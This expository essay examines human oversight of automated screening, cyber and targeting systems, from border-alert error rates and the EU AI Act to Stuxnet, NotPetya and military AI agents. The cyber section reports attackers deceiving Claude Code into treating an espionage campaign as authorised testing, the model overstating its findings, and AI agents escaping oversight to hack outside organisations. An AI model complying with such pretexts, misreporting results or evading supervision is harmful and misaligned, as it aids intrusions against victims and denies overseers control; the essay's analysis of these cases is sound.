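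If an officer spends ten minutes on each alert, the review takes about 8,400 hours. A border agency can afford the five or six full-time staff this would take for a year. The harder problem is the effect on the officers, who would each see more than 9,000 alerts a year but fewer than a hundred real suspects. An officer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every suspect.

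Automation bias may therefore matter less here than the opposite habit of clearing everything. Which prevails probably depends on the penalties for each mistake. An officer may lose their career for letting a terrorist through but face no consequences for holding an innocent family for two hours.

Suppose the officers do fairly well, confirming 90 percent of the true alerts and only 2 percent of the false ones. They clear about 49,000 innocent people, but they also confirm about 1,000 innocent people along with about 446 real suspects, so more than two-thirds of the people on the confirmed list are innocent. They also dismiss about 50 real suspects, ten times as many as the software missed. An agency that counts only the false alarms its reviewers catch would not notice these errors.

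### SKYNET

The NSA's SKYNET program searched phone records from Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers by scoring phone users on how they travelled and whom they called. Journalists published slides about the program in 2015 from the files of Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the slides, the false-alarm rate was 0.18 percent at a threshold that missed half of the known couriers, and fell to 0.008 percent after the agency added other phones to the training examples.

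In Ars Technica in 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup applied these false-positive rates to the 55 million people whose phone data the program covered. A rate of 0.18 percent would wrongly flag about 99,000 people, and a rate of 0.008 percent about 4,400. The rates are unreliable because the agency had only seven known couriers to work with, so missing one more or one fewer changes the share missed by 14 percentage points. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, also objected that testing a model on its training records makes it look better than it is.

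The phone user with the highest score was Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau, who denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who interviews militants travels to the same places as their couriers and talks to some of the same people, so the model's description of his movements may have been correct. An analyst who knew his profession could have quickly explained the score, but the slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. A human review may therefore repeat the model's mistake if the reviewer takes the pattern as proof.

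Grothoff and Porup suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Martin Robbins objected in the Guardian that the evidence did not support this, and he was right about the slides, which do not connect a score to any strike. An agency that finds a courier also has good reason to follow him, since a courier led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, did say in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but without naming SKYNET as a source. Without the records of who reviewed the flags, nobody outside the agency can say whether a flag led to further surveillance, a place on a target list or nothing.

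### What the EU requires of people who check passengers

Europe's screening of air passengers is much better documented. Airlines send their booking records, known as passenger name records or PNR, to a government office called a passenger information unit. The records include itineraries and payment, contact and baggage details. For flights between the EU and other countries, the law requires airlines to send every passenger's data, whether or not the person is suspected of anything. The unit's computers compare the records with databases and preset criteria, and flag any matches, called hits.

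In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld this system but read the rules narrowly. It held that giving the records to a public authority interferes with privacy whatever the authority does with them later, even if no one reads them and the passenger suffers no inconvenience.

The judges cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that human reviewers judged at least five out of six people flagged by the computers to be wrong hits. This is far better than the invented example, in which 99 out of 100 alerts were wrong. But the figures record only the reviewers' verdicts. Some dismissed hits may have been correct, a confirmed hit means only that somebody should look further, and nobody checked the passengers the computers didn't flag.

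Because of these errors, the Court emphasised what EU law calls "individual review by non-automated means". A unit may pass a hit on to the police or another authority only after a person has reviewed it. That authority may not take a decision that significantly affects the passenger based on the automated result alone. Where appropriate, it must prefer the reviewer's finding to the automated result.

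The reviewers must be able to tell whether the hit concerns somebody who may be involved in terrorism or in serious crime connected with air travel, and whether the system is producing discriminatory results. If they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the hit on. Member states must give the units clear rules and objective criteria for the review, as well as enough staff and equipment, and the units must document what they did. These requirements cover the information, competence and authority needed for effective control. The Court set no minimum time for a review, although adequate staffing should help give reviewers enough time.

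The ruling also restricts the software. A unit may compare the records only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. Its criteria must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. For instance, if a last-minute ticket counts against a passenger, years of similar trips for the same employer might count in the passenger's favour.

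The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. One reason is that nobody may be able to work out why such a system produced a hit, which would make human review pointless. It is unclear whether the ban covers a neural network that engineers train once and then freeze. Read literally, it might not, because the network no longer changes its criteria, but the network's hits can be just as hard to explain.

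Passengers also take part in the checking. The authorities must enable them to understand the criteria and the programs well enough to decide whether to go to court, but need not reveal the criteria at that stage. The court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. A legal challenge could catch errors that a reviewer cannot see from the booking record, but only for passengers who know that a hit led to their treatment.

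The campaign group EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that five wrong hits out of six should be enough to show that the method is unsuitable. That doesn't follow from the ratio alone. Doctors use screening tests with worse ratios when the follow-up is cheap and harmless, and a clerk who opens a booking record and closes it again does limited harm. The total number of people affected, or what happens to them before the review, would be stronger grounds for the objection. Thönnes and Vavoula point out on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, that the Court never settled how many false positives are too many. Without a limit, a unit can respond to a worse system by hiring more reviewers.

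### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) extends human oversight to many other systems it classes as high-risk. They include software that border authorities use to assess the risk a traveller poses, and remote biometric identification, which picks people out by their faces or other bodily features, typically at a distance. A passport gate that only confirms that a traveller matches their passport does not count as remote identification.

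Article 14 of the Act mainly regulates design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Under a separate article, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a system can meet all these requirements when it is delivered and still leave an overseer with 20 seconds per case, because the organisation using it decides how many cases there are.

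A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one false match in a hundred. Their mistakes will often not be independent, since both look at the same picture. Requiring a second check also means rejecting more true matches. If each person recognises nine true matches in ten, both will confirm only about 81 in a hundred. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

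The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so a legislature could remove the requirement in most cases where a wrong match leads to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as border control and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

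Even then, the Act will not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a company operates them. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if an intelligence service lends its face-recognition software to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act covers that use. Two agencies could therefore run the same program on the same crowd, and only one would have to meet Article 14. The other would still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the European Court of Human Rights has examined GCHQ's national security surveillance.

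## Human control of cyber operations

An intelligence agency that wants to read a foreign network and an armed force that wants to disable it start in much the same way, by finding out which computers the network contains and getting into them. The two operations may differ only in the last command, so someone who approves the first steps has not necessarily approved the outcome.

| Stage of an attack | What happens | Can a person approve it? |
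|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Somebody names an organisation and a purpose | Yes, usually with days or weeks to spare |
| Reconnaissance | Software maps the target's computers and looks for weaknesses | The search as a whole, but hardly each query |
| Entry | The attacker uses a weakness to get in | Yes, if the software waits |
| Spread | The attacker moves from one computer to others | Yes, if the software waits at each one; no, if it copies itself |
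| Effect | Software copies, alters, deletes or blocks something | Yes, before it starts; a person may also be able to halt slow copying, but rarely a fast deletion |

Attackers choose when to start, so they can usually wait for human approval. A weakness their software finds will probably still be there an hour later. Approval is too slow mainly for individual queries during reconnaissance and for programs that copy themselves.

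People can control a cyber operation before releasing the code by choosing the target, testing the code, and limiting where and for how long it acts. To control the operation while the code is running, they need a connection to the code, a way to see what it is doing, and a command that will take effect in time. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) says that self-propagating malware can cross networks within seconds and may then exceed its operators' ability to monitor or control it. A veto comes too late for such code, so its makers can control it only before release.

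### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. A Belarusian security firm found it in June 2010. Its makers had aimed it at the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The computers controlling the centrifuges had no internet connection, so the code had to reach them on its own and identify them without human confirmation. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

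By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with the Stuxnet worm, some 60 percent of them in Iran. The worm's destructive code did nothing on nearly all of them, because it acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Its makers had also programmed it to stop spreading after a set date in June 2012.

NotPetya had no comparable restraint. On 27 June 2017 its makers released it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself across the networks it reached and scrambled their data beyond recovery. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denies responsibility. Its victims included the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018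 that the code took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

People chose to release both programs, but nobody approved the individual infections. One can describe the code as running with humans out of the loop or as carrying out a human order after a delay. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Haataja holds that such capabilities are best considered tools that human beings use, which fits the second description. A worm would then resemble a bomb with a timer, where the person who set the timer made the decision.

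Both descriptions are correct, but they concern different decisions. Everyone was out of the loop for each infection. Whether an infection also carried out an order depends on what the people who gave the order had decided. Stuxnet's makers had decided which equipment to damage, so the damage at Natanz carried out their order in a fairly strict sense. They had not decided whose computers would carry the worm there. NotPetya's makers had decided roughly who would receive the first copies, but very little about who would receive later ones. Unless somebody foresaw that Maersk's computers would be infected, it is a stretch to say that anyone ordered an attack on them.

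This doesn't excuse the people who released NotPetya, who put themselves out of the loop by choosing code they could not direct or recall. International Law Blog warns that a legal test of subjective intent may depend on information that does not exist, and notes that international law increasingly relies on objective criteria. For a worm, investigators could look for limits on its targets and an expiry date, which they can often read from the code.

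### Four to six decisions per campaign

Other attackers stay connected to their software and make it wait for approval at set points. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such case from September 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful.

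A person entered a target, and a framework that the group had built passed the work in small pieces to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attackers had deceived the model into treating the job as authorised security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that humans intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign. They approved the move from reconnaissance to entry, the use of stolen passwords to go further into the target's systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. In another, the model searched a database for two to six hours, and the person's review took five to twenty minutes.

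The attackers were in the loop at these points by the do-nothing test, because the campaign did not continue until they acted. They did not control individual requests, which came several times a second at the peak. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures who did the work, not who controlled it, since a person can delegate most of the work and still make most of the decisions.

The attackers' reviews probably made the operation more effective, and so left the victims worse off. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. They were humans in the loop with time, competence and authority, but the definition doesn't require the person who approves an action to care about the people it harms.

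Critics doubted Anthropic's account. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other victims recognise the same attack. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had shared such traces privately. In Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), a computer scientist points to the low success rate and the unreliability of AI tools. The researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

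The 90 percent figure is the model's share of the work, not the rate at which it complied with requests. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, misread it when he asked why the model gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time, a question reported in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, made the better point that outsiders don't know how often humans had to intervene. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its estimate of four to six decisions. The company also had to correct its summary a day after publication, because there were thousands of requests in all, often several per second, and not thousands per second as it had claimed.

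The structure of the campaign is less doubtful than the numbers, because Anthropic and its critics agree that it needed people. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and "human intensive". He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, and called it "not fully automatic". Newer models may need less human involvement. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, cites Anthropic's descriptions of its later Mythos preview as able to find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input.

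Approval points also work only if the software stops at them. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), agents from leading AI laboratories escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations in 2026. A supervisor may learn of such an action only after it has ended.

### From detection to response

Defenders can't choose when an attack starts. Their sensors record activity on the network, and software compares it with known attacks or with normal behaviour and raises alerts. A person or a program then judges each alert and responds, for instance by blocking an address, cancelling a password or isolating a computer. Later, people investigate the incident and restore what the attack or the response has broken.

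Defensive systems often respond within milliseconds, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019). That is too fast for a person to approve each block, but a person can write the rule that triggers a block and can reverse the block afterwards. The paper also describes how an adversary who learns a detector's weaknesses can swamp it with false positives. If the software blocks whatever it suspects, such an adversary could make a network cut off its own users, so people need to set limits on automatic blocking beforehand.

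Many intrusions leave people plenty of time to respond after noticing them. Feldman and colleagues mention four people with Russian support who stayed inside Yahoo's network for two years and obtained data on 500 million accounts. If an analyst had taken an hour to confirm the first sign of that intrusion, the delay would have mattered very little.

The time available for repairing known flaws is shrinking, though. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first observed use in an attack. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an hour for later in 2026 and a minute by 2028. If a person needed ten minutes to review a repair, the review would take under 1 percent of a day or a sixth of an hour, but ten times as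 long as a minute. On the tracker's figures, there is still time for human review of an average flaw, and review would become too slow only if the projections hold. For organisations that take weeks to install repairs, the installation delay is a bigger problem than the review.

### Seven machines in Las Vegas

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how well machines could defend software without human operators. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, on 4 August 2016, seven computers competed on an isolated network. Each ran copies of the same programs, which DARPA had commissioned for the contest and seeded with flaws. A machine had to find the flaws, repair its own copies, prove that it could break its rivals' copies, and keep its programs working throughout. The teams that built the machines could not intervene once play began.

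For each program in each round, a machine's score was

score = A × S × E

In DARPA's contest, a machine's score for each program was A × S × E. A measured from 0 to 100 how well the program still worked. S was 2 if no rival broke the program and 1 if any did. E rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke. A machine with a perfectly working, unbroken program that broke three rivals' copies scored 100 × 2 × 1.5 = 300. A repair that stopped the program from working scored 0, however secure it was. Installing a repair also took the program out of service for some time, so leaving a flaw alone could score higher. The machines chose between these options without human help, but DARPA had decided before the contest how to weight security against service.

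Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize. About halfway through the contest it developed a fault and largely stopped submitting new work. Its makers could not intervene, but its earlier lead was enough to win. Mayhem then competed against teams of human hackers at the DEF CON conference and finished last.

The machines found and repaired flaws without help, as intended, but they did not face the decisions that worry commanders. No hospital depended on the programs, every rival had agreed to be attacked, and nobody had to work out who was behind an intrusion. The contest is also ten years old, so Mayhem's defeat by humans is weak evidence about present systems.

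### What American commanders say about automated response

Armed forces now want this kind of speed on real networks. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, said in August 2026 that AI agents cut an attacker's preparation from months to minutes and seconds. "We must field defenses that move just as fast," he said, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*.

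In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command began training AI agents for jobs such as network analyst, first on an isolated test network and then on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human is in the loop for all the agents' work for now. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

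Eubank seems to use "in the loop" loosely. He also said that every team of agents checks in daily with the human team, which checks its work. If an agent changes a setting in the morning and a person looks at it that afternoon, the person has reviewed the change but did not approve it beforehand. The humans may still be in the loop between tasks, since Eubank described them as checking and retraining the agents before the next task.

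The volume of work also makes daily review difficult. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent produces about three months of an officer's work each day, which nobody can check in an afternoon except by sampling it or trusting a summary. He may have been describing one favourable task, but if the gain is anything like that large, the command must either review less or give up much of the speed.

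MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that another Army programme, Project Griffin, is meant to detect malicious activity and respond to it autonomously. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that a human operator then "doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly". He also said that the Army's current monitoring software detects malicious activity with roughly 90 percent success. That figure does not show how often the software raises false alarms, which matters more once the software acts on them. The Army has not settled which actions the agents may take. In The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank asked, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

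### Blocking and striking back

The answer should depend on the action. Let p be the probability that an alert is correct, D the damage that the attack would do while the defenders wait for a person, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Acting at once does less harm on average than waiting if

p × D > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an alert is correct one time in ten, on a network where waiting would allow $100,000 of damage. The expected damage from waiting is $10,000. Isolating an office laptop by mistake costs perhaps $500 in lost work, so the expected loss from acting is $450 and the software should act. Isolating a hospital's medication system by mistake might do $50,000 of harm, so the expected loss is $45,000 and the software should ask a person first. A person can write both rules in advance and be on the loop for the laptop, with the power to reconnect it, and in the loop for the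 medication system.

Striking back means entering or disabling the computer from which an attack seems to come. The computer's owner may be another victim whose machine the attackers have hijacked, so p must now be the probability that the alert is correct and that the software has found the right culprit. C includes harm to a bystander and a possible quarrel with a foreign government, which a network administrator cannot undo. D may also be small, because the defenders can often block the attack first and decide about retaliation later. They then lose little by waiting for an official who can weigh the law, the evidence and the diplomatic consequences. An operator who knows only the network would lack the authority and much of the information for that decision.

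In support of faster retaliation, Feldman and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's finding that tit-for-tat, which answers each hostile move in kind, is a robust way to win cooperation. They consider present government procedures too slow for responding to cyberattacks. But Axelrod's players always knew who had made the last move. When attackers can attack through somebody else's computer, automatic tit-for-tat lets a third party start a fight between two others.

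### The Pentagon's exclusion for cyberspace

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, leaves out cyberspace altogether, so it does not distinguish between blocking and attacking there. The 2012 version did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 version likewise excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The directive therefore does not subject them to its senior review or its requirement to allow appropriate levels of human judgment.

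The law of war still covers cyber operations in an armed conflict, and military lawyers review cyber capabilities that the services intend to use as weapons. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI require people to remain responsible for AI systems and to be able to deactivate those that behave in unintended ways. A classified 2018 presidential memorandum governs who may approve offensive operations. By statute, the department must also notify Congress of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours afterward, so legislators can object only to later operations.

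When the first directive appeared, Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the department wanted more automation in offensive systems because it had to meet threats in real time and lacked specialists to do the work by hand. The Cipher Brief adds that cyber effects do not endanger lives on the scale that physical strikes do. One could also argue that a weapons directive, with its references to munitions and geographic areas, is poorly suited to network software, and that requiring a senior review for every automatic block would be absurd.

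These reasons for separate rules in cyberspace are convincing for defensive blocking but weaker for attacks. Nextgov also reported the worry that mistakes could go unchecked, and NotPetya shows how far a mistake can spread. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request an operator's input. A similar requirement would have ruled out NotPetya. The article in The Cipher Brief itself calls for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects, and a blanket exclusion makes neither distinction.

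The gap will matter more if the Army's plans succeed. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that Army Cyber Command sent to potential contractors about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The programme would use agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called this "incredibly dangerous" and pointed to AI systems that had knowingly attacked unintended targets. It is unclear from the quoted phrases whether a person would approve each target, and the programme is at an early stage and may change. But the directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, so it would not require the programme's designers to provide for that approval.

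The White House has ordered a revision, which offers a chance to narrow the exclusion. Just Security notes that the existing categories also leave unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps belong. For example, an agent might disable an air-defence radar through its network and then send a drone through the gap. The directive covers the drone but not the network attack, although a mistake about the radar could lead directly to the drone's strike.

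## Which people count as the human in the loop

Officials who promise a human in the loop usually mean the last person to approve an action, but that person works with material that many others have prepared. If a program disables the wrong radar and a drone then attacks through the gap, the mistake may not belong to the officer who approved the drone's strike. Someone else may have made it, perhaps months earlier and in another country.

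### One recommendation traced backwards

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an Australian commander who receives a targeting recommendation at 02:47. The software, supplied by an allied country, gives the target a confidence of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours recording the target's routine. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

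The table also includes people who acted earlier, from those who made the software to the minister who allowed its use. It lists the powers that people in these jobs typically have, though these vary by country.

| Person | When he or she acts | What he or she can know | What he or she can change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | In the last ninety seconds | The recommendation, its score and the legal advice | Can refuse or delay this strike |
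| Legal adviser | In thirty seconds, and during earlier planning | The law, the rules of engagement and whatever facts the cell passes on | Can advise against the strike but usually can't forbid it |
| Operator | Minutes before | What the screen shows, and whether the software has behaved oddly that night | Can query the recommendation, or hold it back if procedures allow |
| Analyst | Hours or days before | The target's routine and the gaps in the record | Can correct the file or note a doubt in it |
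| Tester | Months before, and after updates | How often the software was wrong on test data | Can advise against releasing the software |
| Buyer | Months or years before | The price, the specification and the test results | Can demand better tests, clearer screens or full logs, or refuse to buy |
| Engineer | Months or years before, and at each update | How the model works and where it is weak | Can change the model, the threshold and the screen |
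| Data labeller | Often years before | One image and a page of instructions | Can change one label or turn down the work |
| Company | From the contract onwards | Its own product, but little about secret operations | Can set terms, refuse to sell or withhold updates |
| Minister | Before and throughout the operation | General policy and summaries from officials | Can forbid a type of use or end a programme |

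The commander is in the loop for this strike under the do-nothing test, because the strike does not happen if the commander stays silent. The tester could do nothing that night without changing the outcome, but the commander needs what the tester knows. A confidence of 0.94 should mean that about 94 in every 100 recommendations with this score are correct, but it means that only if somebody has checked the scores on data like tonight's. If a tester found that only 80 in 100 were correct at night, the error rate would be 20% instead of 6%, and the screen would still show 0.94.

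The Cove article suggests that the operator read out the score, the model's identifier and any doubts about the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. This helps only if the commander knows how that version of the model performed in testing. The article also proposes a trigger for repeating the legal review after a supplier updates, retrains or replaces a model. Otherwise the commander may be using software that lawyers have not approved.

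### The people who labelled images for Project Maven

Data labellers are the furthest from the strike and know the least about it. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software that American forces used in Iran. It began in 2017 with 38 classes of object for computers to find in drone video, according to Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work. Labellers had to mark the training examples by hand.

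The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google, then a Maven contractor, had outsourced image labelling to Figure Eight, a company that pays people around the world for small online tasks. Some of its workers earned as little as a dollar an hour. They apparently did not know that the images were for a military project.

A careless labeller does less damage than one might think, because companies can give the same image to several people and take the majority answer. If each of three labellers is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

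3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. But suppose the instructions say that any pickup truck with a covered load is a military vehicle. All three labellers will then give the same wrong label to a farmer's truck, and a vote among three hundred would not help. Whoever wrote the instructions had far more influence than any labeller.

Google's own staff had more power than the labellers because they knew what the work was for and Google could not easily replace them. After thousands of them signed a protest letter, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract. A gig worker who labels data can help cause an attack without having any control over it, so it would be unjust to hold that worker responsible for a strike on the farmer's truck. But an investigator who ignored the labels would not find out why the strike happened.

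### Narrow, wide and distributed answers

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop narrowly, as someone involved in "a single, particular decision" that an algorithm helps to make. The three law professors use this definition because they think lawmakers do, but they argue that it is misleading. It includes both a supervisor with a veto and a person whose approval the machine needs, whether or not either is effective.

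Treating the person at the screen as the human in the loop helps investigators, because that person has a name, a rank and a login they can check. But it hides the causes of many mistakes. Crootof and colleagues criticise the ICRC's 2018 focus on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets because it left out the people who build or train target-recommendation software. They see a similar gap in the EU's data protection law. Its rule on automated decisions applies to decisions a machine makes alone, so it may not cover a program whose ranking an official nearly always follows.

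James Baker defines the human in the loop broadly, arguing that somebody is always in the loop because people write and deploy the code. Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of technology law at Georgetown University, likewise writes that "humans will always be in the loop", since people and machines depend on each other. This is true, but it doesn't work as a standard because every system would meet it, including a landmine.

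The wide answer is more useful for deciding who should be liable when something goes wrong. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on civilian AI products, proposes shifting legal liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. A minister who says there is always a human in the loop because engineers wrote the software should therefore expect to be asked what those engineers will be held responsible for.

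Under the distributed answer, humans exercise control across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets. Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how air forces plan strikes, argued in 2019 that a pilot may release a guided bomb without seeing the target, using coordinates that planners supplied. Watching the pilot then reveals little about how humans control the attack. In a 2020 paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli followed human decisions from the political level down to the people who carry out an attack. The same year, the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI proposed combining limits on the weapon, limits on where armed forces use it, and human supervision.

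Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, treats the capacity to decide and act as shared between people and machines. She objects to a British military planning principle that gives each task to whichever does it better, human or machine. Working with a machine changes what the person does. For example, an analyst who starts each day with a ranked list of suspects may stop looking for people who are not on it.

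This answer explains more than the other two, but it lets everyone in the process assume that somebody else will catch a mistake. Suppose five people handle a recommendation, each as carefully as if working alone, and each catches a given error half the time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If each relaxes because there are four others and catches it only one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The figures are invented and hold only if the five work independently, but they show how adding people can weaken a check.

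An armed force that distributes control therefore still has to name one person for each decision and one who is responsible for how the decisions fit together. The narrow answer also still helps identify who could have stopped a particular strike, but it does little to explain why the strike needed to be stopped.

### Nine reasons to have a human there

Who should be in the loop also depends on what that person is meant to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a lawmaker might have in mind and note that one person often fills several. The security examples in the table illustrate their categories.

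| Role | Security example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective: fixes errors, allows for circumstances or counters bias | An analyst finds that a suspected courier is a journalist | Independent evidence and the power to change the result |
| Resilience: takes over or stops the system in an emergency | A crew works an air-defence gun by hand after its computer crashes | Manual controls and regular practice |
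| Justificatory: gives reasons | A border officer explains why a traveller may not enter | An understanding of how the software reached its result |
| Dignitary: shows respect for the person affected | An officer hears a detained traveller before deciding | Time to listen |
| Accountability: answers for the outcome | A commander signs a strike order | Real authority, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in: serves as proof that somebody has acted | An agency announces that staff look at every alert | Only to be there |
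| Friction: slows things down | A second official must sign before a retaliatory cyberattack | Permission to take time |
| Warm body: keeps a human job | An air force keeps pilots in aircraft that software could fly | Only to be there |
| Interface: connects users with the machine | A clerk enters a visa applicant's answers in a scoring program | The ability to translate between the two |

Corrective review can help a great deal and still leave many errors. Michigan used a program called MIDAS that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. Human review did not make the system reliable, and it may not account for the whole difference, since the two groups of cases may have differed in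 other ways.

The importance of each role also depends on the setting. When the target is a missile, there is no person whose dignity an air-defence crew must respect, so the crew's job is mostly to correct errors and take over when the system fails. A traveller detained by police may want an explanation even if a person could not make the computer more accurate.

People do not always admit what role they want the human in the loop to fill. Crootof and colleagues observe that fighter pilots strongly resist the idea that drones can replace them, and that professionals often defend their jobs by saying they catch errors. A pilot can want to keep the job and also catch errors. But if a government only wants fewer errors, better software might help more than another pilot, and legislators cannot compare the two if the concern about jobs is left unstated.

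Correcting errors and taking the blame call for different people. A good corrector is close to the evidence, perhaps a junior analyst who knows the district and can say "I don't know" without being punished. The person who takes the blame should have had power over staffing, pace and equipment, and is usually someone senior. If the junior analyst must do both, fear of blame may lead the analyst to agree with the computer, because that is easier to defend afterwards than overruling it. An organisation that only wants someone to blame doesn't need that person to be competent, and the three professors write that a "mere powerless presence" may be enough for such a "liability sponge".

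### The USS John S. McCain

The American destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. According to Crootof and colleagues, citing ProPublica, the ship's new navigation system had been error-prone, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let the crew accidentally transfer steering between stations.

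Investigations by the Navy and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that shortly after 05:20, as the ship approached a busy strait, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both course and speed. He ordered a sailor at the neighbouring console to take over the speed control. While making the change, the crew also transferred the steering.

The display did show which station had the steering, but the type was so small that neither sailor noticed. The helmsman's commands had no effect because the other console was now in control, and he mistakenly reported that the ship had lost steering. The destroyer began to turn left. When the second sailor tried to slow down, the command reached only one of the two propeller shafts because their controls were not linked, and the ship turned more sharply. The collision happened about three minutes after the transfer.

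A human was in the loop for steering the whole time, but the crew didn't know which one. A rule requiring human control of the rudder would have changed nothing, but larger type or requiring both stations to confirm a transfer of steering might have prevented the accident.

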